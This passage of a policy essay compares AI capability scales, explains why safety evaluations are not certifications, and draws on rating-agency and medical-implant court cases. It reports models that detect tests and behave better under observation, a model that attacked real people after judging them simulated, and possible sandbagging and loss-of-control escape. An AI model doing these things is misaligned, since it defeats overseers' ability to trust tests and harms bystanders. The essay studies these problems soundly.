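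By the same calculation, 91% of people score below the median on at least one of the ten faculties, so they would fit the framework's description of a system with "significant cognitive weaknesses". Burnell and colleagues also think a system that lags behind humans on even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If "lagging" means scoring below the median, most people would fail this standard too.

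Burnell and colleagues call their framework a starting point, not a definitive account of cognition. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need "further scrutiny" before anyone drew conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They do not require a system to beat the best person in the sample, partly because the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to calculate. This is a sensible retreat from the 2023 definition of Superhuman, which requires outperforming everyone.

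They also warn that cognitive tests cannot replace tests of a system in its intended use, and that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They recommend testing whole systems, including built-in tools, but acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness. If a system can search the internet during a history test, for example, the test no longer measures its memory.

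The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, so the framework has not yet been used to place a real one. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework and launched a public competition to build the tests it needs.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD has placed real systems on the scales of its AI Capability Indicators, which it released in June 2025 after five years of work. Thirty experts developed the indicators and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The nine scales cover language, vision, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, knowledge (including learning and memory), metacognition (including critical thinking), the manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything that people can do.

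The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best AI of November 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 for the other five capabilities. The experts based these ratings on benchmark results and competitions where they could, and on their own judgement where no adequate test existed.

The language rating shows how much judgement this takes. The experts put large language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 because the models invented information and could not reason analytically in a well-formed way. They chose level 3 because the models had most of its other features. This follows the overview's rule that a system must have "most aspects" of a level. But the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a chapter of the same report, says that AI ranked at a level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up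 to that level, although a specific system may lack some. Under this stricter rule, the experts would have had to find the missing features in some other system or choose level 2.

Even the description of level 3 varies. The overview's description requires "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", while the OECD's full version requires only "some forms" of problem solving, logic and social reasoning. The full version makes the rating easier to defend, but a policy maker who reads only the overview will think that the models of 2024 reasoned better than the experts believed.

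Each level also combines several dimensions (for example, six for language and seven for social interaction). GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both received level 2 for social interaction, but GPT-4o had a strong social memory and no body, while AIBO had a body and basic perception but was worse at solving social problems. On the problem-solving scale, language models could handle questions in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but could solve only level 1 kinds of problems. The overall problem-solving rating of 2 came from older planning programs that work in narrow fields. The level 3 for creativity came from AlphaZero, a game-playing program. The nine ratings therefore do not describe any single system, and would not show general intelligence even if all were much higher.

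Averaging the ratings, which gives about 2.4, would also be a mistake because the same level number means different things on different scales. The OECD notes that AI's tendency to invent information disappears only at level 5 of the knowledge scale, while the ability to evaluate knowledge critically appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The designers also put the steps that AI had already achieved at the bottom of each scale and the rest at the top, which is why every rating is 2 or 3. If they had divided the early steps more finely, the same systems would have scored higher.

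### A beta version for checking companies' claims

The OECD published the indicators as a beta version and listed their weaknesses. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and many researchers may disagree with the ratings. But it also writes that the framework gives policy makers the tools they need to "independently verify claims from technology leaders", and suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence.

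A policy maker might want to verify Jensen Huang's statement that AGI has arrived. Under the OECD's suggestion, AGI would have to match people at handling objects and controlling robots, so a purely digital system such as GPT-6 Astra could not qualify, however well it reasoned. This requirement conflicts with the OECD's description of AGI as AI that matches people's cognitive and social abilities. Even without the physical scales, the policy maker would need new ratings, because the published ones are older than Astra. Those ratings would be hard for a policy maker to produce, since the upper levels often lack tests and depend on experts' estimates. The indicators can help a policy maker ask a company better questions, such as which level of metacognition it claims and on what evidence, but asking them isn't independent verification.

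Updates would make the indicators more useful for this purpose. In the OECD's June 2025 post *From PISA to AI*, the team promised to update the scales in early 2026 and to rate reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, in the next edition. That edition does not seem to have appeared. In June 2026 the project's own page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed a new study based on the indicators but no new ratings. In July the OECD's page for the report still presented the indicators as a beta version, with a first full version to follow.

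That study, from May 2026, compares AI's levels on the nine scales with the levels that different occupations require. It combines the differences into what the OECD calls an AI Capability Gap index. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support had the lowest total gap, meaning AI was closest to the levels those jobs require.

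Adding such gaps assumes that the steps between levels are equal. Suppose one job needs two more levels of language ability than AI has, and another needs one more level of vision and one more of manipulation. Both have a total gap of 2, but the scales don't show that AI is equally close to doing both jobs. The index can still rank jobs roughly, especially if the ranking stays the same when the levels are given different numbers. However, if the index uses the published ratings, its "current" AI was 18 months old when the study came out.

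The OECD cautioned that the index does not predict automation or job loss. *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (InvestmentNews, 2026) nevertheless presented it as identifying the workers who face "the most immediate displacement risk".

### OpenAI's five levels

A Bloomberg report made OpenAI's scale public in July 2024. Goldman (2024) recounts in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the company had shown it to employees at a staff meeting, and that a spokesperson described it. Level 1 is conversational chatbots. Level 2 is "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Level 3 is agents that can take actions, level 4 is AI that can aid invention, and level 5 is AI that can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI placed itself at level 1, close to level 2.

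Goldman mentions no tests, thresholds or stated limits for the scale. OpenAI may have had some internally, but outsiders could not check its placement on the scale or predict the next one. The scale also did not include AGI. Goldman asked whether AGI would arrive at level 4, level 5 or beyond, and observed that not knowing might suit the company, whose board could decide when AGI had arrived.

The levels also differ in kind. Levels 1 and 2 concern conversation and reasoning, level 3 concerns taking action, level 4 concerns invention, and level 5 concerns the scale of the work. Systems may therefore not reach them in order. For example, a program that suggests new molecules to chemists aids invention even if it can't hold a conversation or book a flight.

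### The four AI scales compared

| Scale | Who places systems | Evidence | Stated limits | Means of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (2023) | Its designers, provisionally | Published results and their own estimates | No benchmark; tasks and pass mark left open | A "living benchmark", not yet built; the paper itself revised in 2025 |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework (2026) | Nobody so far | Secret tasks, a human sample and an outside audit, all still to come | A starting point; even top profiles need scrutiny; no substitute for tests in use | Future versions, with no dates |
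| OECD indicators (2025) | The OECD's expert group | Benchmarks and competitions, with expert judgement where tests are missing | Beta version; inconsistent human baselines; ratings open to dispute | Regular updates, the first due in early 2026 |
| OpenAI's five levels (2024) | OpenAI | None reported | None reported | None reported |

A level number means little without the name of its scale, as the ratings of 2024's chatbots show. OpenAI put its own technology at level 1. Chatbots were also at level 1 on DeepMind's scale, but there it meant that they were general systems whose performance was only Emerging. The OECD gave GPT-4o level 3 for language and level 2 for social interaction. These ratings could all be correct, because the three organizations described different things and numbered them separately.

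The OECD has the strongest claim to independence, because it sells no AI models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both placed their own systems, including AlphaFold, on scales they had designed. But independence alone does not make a rating a certificate. The OECD's experts chose a level on each scale by judging whether AI met most of a paragraph-long description, which another panel could interpret differently. The general scales published in *Nature* in 2026 come closer to measurement, because a model's level depends on its success rate rather than a panel's interpretation.

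## Evaluations that say they are not certifications

The OECD's experts worked mostly from published results, but government institutes and a few nonprofits test new AI models directly, often before release. They look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for tendencies to deceive or disobey, rather than for general intelligence. Because few other outsiders examine the models as closely, readers could easily mistake a favourable report for a certificate. The testers say it is not one, and better science could remove some but not all of their reasons for saying so.

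### What the testers say

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs Britain's AI Safety Institute, limited the institute's role from the start. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that evaluations would not aim to "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" and that the institute would not be responsible for any release decisions. DSIT also warned that tests might miss the limits of a system's abilities and might not show that its safeguards work.

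Three months later the AI Safety Institute (2024) went further, calling its evaluations "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety" and offering its feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". It described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator.

The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has also given a scientific reason for not certifying systems. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the science as "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as a form of certification. That reason would no longer apply if the science matured, whereas the institute could maintain that certification is not its job however good its tests became.

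The institute also uses "certification" to mean confident assurance that a system is safe. This is a stronger sense than ISO/IEC's, in which a certificate attests only that an object meets a stated requirement. Under ISO/IEC's definition, a body could certify that a team of ten experts failed to get past a model's safeguards in 40 hours, without calling the model safe. The institute's scientific reason therefore counts only against certificates of safety.

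The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026 it published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge" and that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The guidance is voluntary, but NIST expects benchmark reports to inform procurement decisions.

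An international network of government AI institutes followed in July with a best-practice document for testers (NAAIMES, 2026). The document leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope, so a tester could follow all its advice and still have no guidance on what a score implies about a product.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, states the limits of individual results. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's abilities quickly. It could not establish one, and the model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, and said it would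 need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to be more confident.

Developers make similar admissions about their own tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic placed the model below its higher threshold for chemical and biological risk but held that judgement "with some uncertainty". In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. In a section on the limitations of that argument, it concedes that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

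Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It said incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Such a judgement can change as evidence arrives, whereas readers may treat a certificate as settled until it expires. But Anthropic was judging its own product, as OpenAI was when it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", so in ISO/IEC's terms each judgement could be at most a declaration.

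### Why failing to find an ability proves little

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test sets a lower bound on a model's abilities. If a model breaks into a test server, it can do at least that. If it fails, it may be unable to break in, or the testers may not have given it the right prompt, the tools it needed or enough attempts.

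Even a small chance of success matters when users can try many times. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 1% of attempts. Testers who run the task ten times have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while a user who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one.

Better statistics can reduce errors due to chance. In its report AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. The method estimates how accurate a model would be on questions beyond those asked, and how uncertain that estimate is. This helps a tester who has too few questions, but it cannot reveal an ability that none of the questions brought out.

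Statistics are less help with elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. The UK institute tries different prompts, gives models extra training and tools, and works around their safeguards. It says it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the best performance a well-motivated person could draw out. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed greatly between two harnesses, which shows that the gap can be large.

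Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on certain tasks and then score it on the same tasks, the score partly reflects those adjustments. The institute therefore uses separate tasks for adjusting prompts and for scoring.

Researchers can narrow the gap between tested and possible performance, but they cannot test a model with a tool that nobody has invented yet. If someone releases a better harness next year, a model that failed this year may pass without being changed. Testers can still make a limited negative claim, for example that a named team with specified tools did not succeed in six weeks. That claim stays true but becomes less useful as methods improve.

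METR's problem with Mythos 5, by contrast, was a shortage of sufficiently hard tasks, which more money and time could fix. But the shortage will return with each stronger model, and experts may eventually struggle to write tasks that the best models fail.

### Dangers and versions that nobody tested

Testers have to choose what to look for. The UK institute began with misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards, and wrote in 2024 that it could not test every released model. It also found that a model's performance can vary greatly even within cybersecurity, so a poor result on one kind of cybersecurity work is weak evidence about the others.

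Limited time also restricts what evaluations can cover. The institute described tiered testing, in which quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report. Worrying results lead to closer testing, and the most thorough tests can take several weeks. The institute acknowledged that it did not know how well the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones. If the quick tests missed 20% of dangerous models and the thorough tests missed 5% of the rest, together they would miss 24%, and improving the thorough tests could not bring this below 20%.

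More staff and better tests would help with these problems, but some dangers may be impossible to test realistically. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI escape human control. Three members of the team independently rated whether each study measured the right property, covered all of it and would generalize to real use. No study rated high on the last criterion, called external validity.

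For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and colleagues think that high external validity may be "structurally unachievable under responsible research practices". A fully realistic test of whether a system can spread across the internet and resist removal would give it the chance to do so. Testers therefore have to use a simulation and justify applying its results to the real world. Aircraft engineers can break a wing in a hangar and learn how it would hold up in flight because they understand how the forces compare. AI researchers might eventually develop a theory that allows the same kind of inference, but without one, more simulations cannot make up for the lack of a realistic test.

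The system people use may also differ from the one evaluators tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. A test of Mythos gives a better idea of what the underlying model can do, and a test of Fable shows what the public can get it to do.

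Readers need test results from both before and after a company adds safeguards to a model. A model with safeguards may refuse to help with an attack, but only a test without them shows how much help it could give if somebody got past them. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, most AI companies report only one of the two. Companies could correct this now, without any scientific advance, by reporting both and testing again after each significant change.

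Updates are a further problem. *Safety first?* (2024), a report by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, warns of a "bait-and-switch" in which evaluators test one version of a model and companies then build products on another. The report also argues that safety depends on how people use a product, so testing the model alone reveals little about safety. A chatbot might give sensible general advice about sleep but be dangerous in an app that adjusts patients' medication. Developers can test known uses, but nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model in advance, because customers keep inventing new ones. A certificate could avoid this difficulty only by being limited to particular uses.

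The UK institute is a research organization within a government department and has no legal power to approve or block models, but Parliament could give it that power. Governments could also agree on common tests. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic object to the differences between the British and American institutes' methods. New powers would make an approval decision possible, and common methods would make decisions easier to compare across countries, but neither would strengthen the evidence behind them.

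### Models that suspect a test

A test of how a model tends to behave is a good guide to its behaviour in use only if the test resembles use. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. OpenAI has observed something similar in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

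Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), reports that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said in November that this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

Suppose evaluators observe no misconduct in 1,000 test runs. If the runs are representative of real use, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate of misconduct is below 0.3%. Now suppose that the model suspects a test in 96% of the runs, always behaves well when it does, and never suspects one in real use. Then only the other 40 runs provide evidence about real use, and at the same confidence level they show only that the rate is below about 7%.

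This is close to the worst case. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave as it would otherwise. It may also suspect a test just as often when working for real customers, in which case the 1,000 runs are representative. Evaluators therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use and how that suspicion changes its behavior.

There is little published evidence on that change. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. Awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are not comparable with the British figure of 96%, which counts cases in which the model merely considered that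 it might be in a test. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model its behaviour is being measured can make that behaviour look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the setting measured behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used a single setting. Still, a change this large is a good reason for developers to run the same comparison more widely.

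Models can also behave worse when they believe a situation is unreal. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

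Test awareness has little effect on findings that a model can do something. Suspecting a test does not enable a model to solve mathematics problems beyond its ability, so a correct solution still sets a lower bound on that ability. But a model might deliberately do badly, which gives evaluators another reason to distrust failures. Test awareness mainly undermines reassuring results about conduct, which a certificate of safety would need.

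The evidence in this area also ages quickly. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, "weakly implausible" based on evidence about models released up to mid-2025. Findings on test awareness from late 2026 point the other way. More realistic tests could make models less likely to suspect they are being tested, and developers could try to train models to behave the same whether or not they suspect a test. Monitoring real use would supply evidence that does not depend on tests, but it would come too late to inform the original release.

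### Whether the public needs more than this

*Safety first?* accepts most of these limits but draws a harsher conclusion. Based on conversations with dozens of specialists, it says the UK institute's approach was failing to provide "appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe". A disclaimer doesn't answer this criticism, because the public still lacks the assurance that the institute declines to give.

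Their main comparison is with medicines. A drug company must show a regulator that its product is safe and effective for a stated purpose, and the regulator can refuse approval. In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute could neither compel access to a model nor stop its release. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given it their latest models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute called for legal powers to obtain models and training data and to block releases, and noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run.

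Access has improved since then. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that the institute tests leading systems before and after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's experts went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules between model generations, though every system could still be bypassed in some way.

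These results weaken the Ada Lovelace Institute's claim that a testing regime "is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers". Testers without such powers can find weaknesses for developers to fix, though the figures do not show how much of the improvement was due to the testers. The claim is stronger when a developer refuses to fix a serious weakness, because testers can then publish their findings or try to persuade the company, but they can't stop the release.

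A regulator with approval powers would still have to decide from incomplete tests, as drug regulators do, because clinical trials can miss rare side effects. But if a law requires developers to provide enough evidence before release, missing evidence delays the product, whereas under a voluntary system they can release it without that evidence. The disagreement is therefore partly about who should bear the burden of this uncertainty.

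Some proposals would offer more assurance than an informal test but less than a certificate of safety. Accountants already distinguish levels of assurance. After a limited review, they report that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong, while after a full audit they give an opinion that the accounts are fair. Miles Brundage, who drew up the list of ten tasks for AGI with Gary Marcus, proposed similar grades with colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Their four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Auditors would use confidential information to examine a company's models and its safety claims and practices.

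An assurance grade would help readers interpret work such as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three METR researchers call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They also disclose that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing and they changed no conclusions. The disclosure matters because readers would never see a review that a company had vetoed. A low grade would show at a glance that the researchers had checked an argument but had not independently examined the system.

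Higher levels would require much more access. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to check four claims about whether a model undermines its developers:

- Training did not reward the model for doing so.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
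- Monitors would detect any reasoning aimed at doing so.

An outside test is mainly evidence about the second claim. To check the other claims, evaluators need training records, logs of internal use and evidence about the monitors. They could find misconduct in those records even if the model behaved perfectly in every test, which would partly make up for test awareness. But evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to depend on its goodwill, so their contracts would have to protect their independence.

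Graded audits still need evidence that higher grades provide more assurance. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that the institute found limited evidence that current AI assurance methods work. Researchers could plant known problems in test systems and count how many each level of audit finds. If the highest level found no more than the lowest, the grades would measure only the effort put into an audit.

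A high grade also doesn't indicate how demanding the claim is. Auditors could reach the highest level of assurance that a company had followed a weak safety policy.

### Who answers for a favourable report

The UK institute disclaims responsibility for release decisions, but it wants its results to influence them. In *Early lessons*, its staff call evaluations "a key tool for decision-makers" who must judge whether a system's safeguards are sufficient to deploy it. They also list public confidence among the benefits of independent testing.

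A building surveyor is in a similar position. The client decides whether to buy the house, and the surveyor cannot promise that the roof will never leak, but the surveyor is still responsible for the quality of the advice. A surveyor who overlooks a large hole in the roof cannot excuse the report by saying that the client made the decision.

Developers use outside findings to support their own conclusions. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as low and added that METR's external testing had "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That sentence adds METR's credibility to the company's judgement without stating how extensive the tests were. METR did not choose the wording, but it could foresee that a company would cite a favourable result.

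Other organizations may already use evaluations for some of the purposes that certificates serve. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to address evaluation for certification, arguing that test results increasingly inform credentials, legal compliance and insurance. The Box Commons is little known, however, and its comment is weak evidence of how common this is.

An evaluator could reply that the company would have released the model anyway. Whether that is true depends on what the company would have done after an unfavourable report. If it would have delayed the release or added safeguards, the favourable report made a difference. If it would have changed nothing, the report had no effect on the release, but then the evaluation was not working as the early warning that the UK institute wants it to be. An institute that expects companies to act on its unfavourable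 reports therefore cannot consistently give this reply.

Evaluators, including the institute, are responsible for using sound methods, reporting them accurately, and objecting publicly when a company presents their work as an approval they never gave. They are not responsible for everything that follows from an evaluation. A company that hides information, changes the model after the test or ignores a stated limit is to blame for doing so.

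## What disclaimers do, and whether readers heed them

A company that quotes a favourable evaluation can easily leave out the evaluator's disclaimers. How much that matters depends on whether the disclaimers were written to help readers interpret the result or mainly to protect the publisher. Courts have examined this difference in financial and medical cases where people lost money or needed surgery after relying on an expert's approval.

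### Four purposes

| Purpose | Typical form | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the inference | A high score does not show that X | A reader who accepts it changes their estimate of the system, even if nobody could ever sue |
| Limiting liability | We do not warrant that this is accurate | The publisher would have no reason to include it if nobody could sue |
| Marking authority | Someone else decides whether to release the system | It would remain true if the tests were perfect |
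| Protecting a reputation | A caveat well below a bold headline | The publisher cites it when criticized but stays silent when others repeat the headline without it |

ARC Prize's statement that saturating its games does not prove AGI limits what readers should infer from a result, because anyone who accepts it has less reason to believe Jensen Huang's announcement. When the UK's AI Safety Institute declined in 2024 to give warranties about its feedback, it was limiting its liability, and a developer could not learn from the disclaimer which findings were likely to be wrong. The institute's statement that it makes no release decisions describes the limits of its authority, and would be true even if its tests never missed a danger.

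The fourth purpose is the hardest to establish because it concerns motive. ARC Prize made both bold and cautious statements about what its games could show, and it put its denial in the post that announced Astra's results, where reporters would see it. That placement is evidence against a critic who dismisses the caution as cover. Silence after a misleading news story is only weak evidence for the critic's view, since a small organization cannot answer every story.

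One sentence in a disclaimer often serves several purposes. Credit rating agencies, such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's, grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. *Liability of credit rating agencies* (De Bruyne, 2016) quotes a standard disclaimer that describes a rating as an opinion on credit quality, "not a guarantee of performance" and not a recommendation to buy, sell or hold. Denying a guarantee limits what readers should infer from a rating, because a borrower rated AAA, the highest grade, can still default. Denying a recommendation leaves the decision to the investor. Agencies have also cited the whole sentence in court to avoid compensating investors, a defence that can fail even when the sentence achieves its other two purposes.

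### Why publishers avoid the word "certify"

American securities law once exempted rating agencies from a liability that auditors face. A company that offers securities to the public files a registration statement, and an auditor who certifies accounts in it can be liable as an expert if they are wrong. Ratings in the same document did not count as certified by an expert, so the agencies did not have this liability.

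Congress removed the exemption in July 2010. An issuer then needed an agency's written consent to include a rating, and an agency that consented could be liable as an expert. De Bruyne recounts that the agencies refused to consent. Issuers could no longer offer asset-backed securities, which give investors a share of the payments on a pool of loans, and the market for them froze. In July 2011 a congressional committee approved removing the liability.

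The agencies were willing to publish their grades but not to let them count as an expert's certified work. An agency that trusted its ratings could still refuse this, because rare claims can cost more than it earns in fees. Suppose an agency earns $100,000 for each rating, and one rating in a thousand leads to a successful claim for $200 million. The expected cost of claims is then $200,000 per rating, twice the fee.

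AI evaluators could reason in the same way, although the UK institute's published explanation is that the science is immature. If a certified product does not meet the stated requirements, an injured customer can point to a specific false statement. But a report that a team found no way past a model's safeguards in 40 hours would still be true if someone got past them after another hour of work.

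Avoiding the word offers only partial protection, however. Courts can also ask what a publisher's statement led readers to believe and whether the publisher had good grounds for it.

### A AAA rating that its disclaimers did not protect

In 2006 the bank ABN Amro invented a financial product that was in effect a bet on two indices of the cost of insuring corporate debt. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, the judge, Jagot (2012), agreed with evidence that the product was "grotesquely complicated". It could multiply an investor's exposure by up to 15 and tended to increase the bet after losses, which ABN Amro itself compared to a gambler's strategy of doubling the stake.

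To earn a AAA rating, the product had to default in fewer than 0.728% of simulated futures. The result depended heavily on volatility, or how sharply the indices moved. ABN Amro told S&P that their average volatility had been 15%, when it had been about 28%. S&P could easily have calculated the figure but did not. S&P also assumed that one unfavourable market condition would last one year, although its own modelling showed that the product would miss the AAA standard if the condition lasted two.

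By October 2006 S&P had decided that the volatility assumption should be 25%. The next version of the product, the Rembrandt 2006-3 notes, would have failed at that figure. S&P rated them AAA without modelling them, treating them as a copy of an earlier version. One of its senior analysts wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model".

Local Government Financial Services, a firm that took deposits from councils in New South Wales, bought A$45 million of the notes and sold about A$16 million of them to 13 councils that later sued. The notes cashed out automatically during the financial crisis, and the councils got back less than 10% of what they had invested.

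Jagot found that the AAA rating conveyed to investors that S&P considered the notes' capacity to meet their obligations "extremely strong", and that it had reached this opinion on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. She found that neither was true and that S&P knew this. In June 2014, in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council*, three appeal judges upheld the findings that S&P had been negligent and that both S&P and ABN Amro had engaged in misleading or deceptive conduct. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) describes the trial judgment, which the appeal judges largely confirmed, as probably the first of its kind against a rating agency.

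S&P's disclaimers failed for different reasons, which Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia* and De Bruyne explain:

- S&P had disclaimed responsibility for losses in a report that it issued before the sale. The court held that this did not apply to the implied statement that S&P had used reasonable care.
- Its letters stated that a rating was not investment advice. The court agreed, but the councils were not complaining about advice. They had relied on an expert opinion about creditworthiness.
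- S&P also argued that investors should not use ratings to make investment decisions. The court found this inconsistent with the reason that anyone pays for ratings. Interpreting the disclaimers as excluding all care and skill would make ratings "futile".

The court also thought that an agency which wants to exclude liability should at least display the disclaimer far more prominently.

The court accepted the disclaimers' point that a rating is an opinion, not a guarantee or a statement of fact. The councils won because S&P lacked reasonable grounds for its opinion. They would probably have lost if S&P had modelled the notes carefully and the crisis had ruined them anyway. The disclaimers limited what investors could infer about the notes, but S&P still had to do the analysis that a rating implied.

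"This is not advice" is true of every rating, so it could not have warned investors about this one. A more specific statement might have protected them. If S&P had written that it took the volatility figure from the bank selling the product and had not checked it, a cautious buyer would have had a good reason to wait. The METR researchers who reviewed Anthropic's risk report disclosed a similar limit when they wrote that they had worked only from the company's own document.

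Other courts may not follow *Bathurst*. CMS's *Financial lines* suggests that a duty of care is much harder to establish when investors can assess the risk themselves or pay someone to do it. Under a European rule from 2013, investors can claim from a rating agency only if it broke specified obligations intentionally or through gross negligence. Some American judges have been as sceptical of disclaimers as the Australian ones. De Bruyne reports that a court, in a case brought by an Abu Dhabi bank, called the standard wording "unavailing and insufficient" to protect agencies that issued misleading ratings.

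### A certificate for procedures, and patients who relied on it

From October 2002, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with an undeclared silicone gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was PIP's "notified body", an organization that a European government appoints to check manufacturers before they sell certain products. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997, renewed that approval three times, and certified the design of the implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, PIP became insolvent, and courts later convicted its managers.

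According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company's role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products". A manufacturer can have excellent written procedures and still make a product that doesn't follow them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limit, since it covers a company's management of AI and not its models. TÜV Rheinland also points out that PIP systematically deceived it, and that French criminal courts recognized it as a victim of the fraud.

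Courts disagreed on whether that was enough. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable to patients in 2013, while every German court that had considered the question found the opposite. In one German case, Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

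Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice to interpret the European directive on medical devices. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) sets out the answer:

- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records.
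- If there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- The purpose of the body's involvement is to protect the people who end up using the devices.
- National law determines when a body that culpably fails in its duties is liable to those people, provided that the national rules treat European claims no worse than similar domestic ones and leave a workable remedy.

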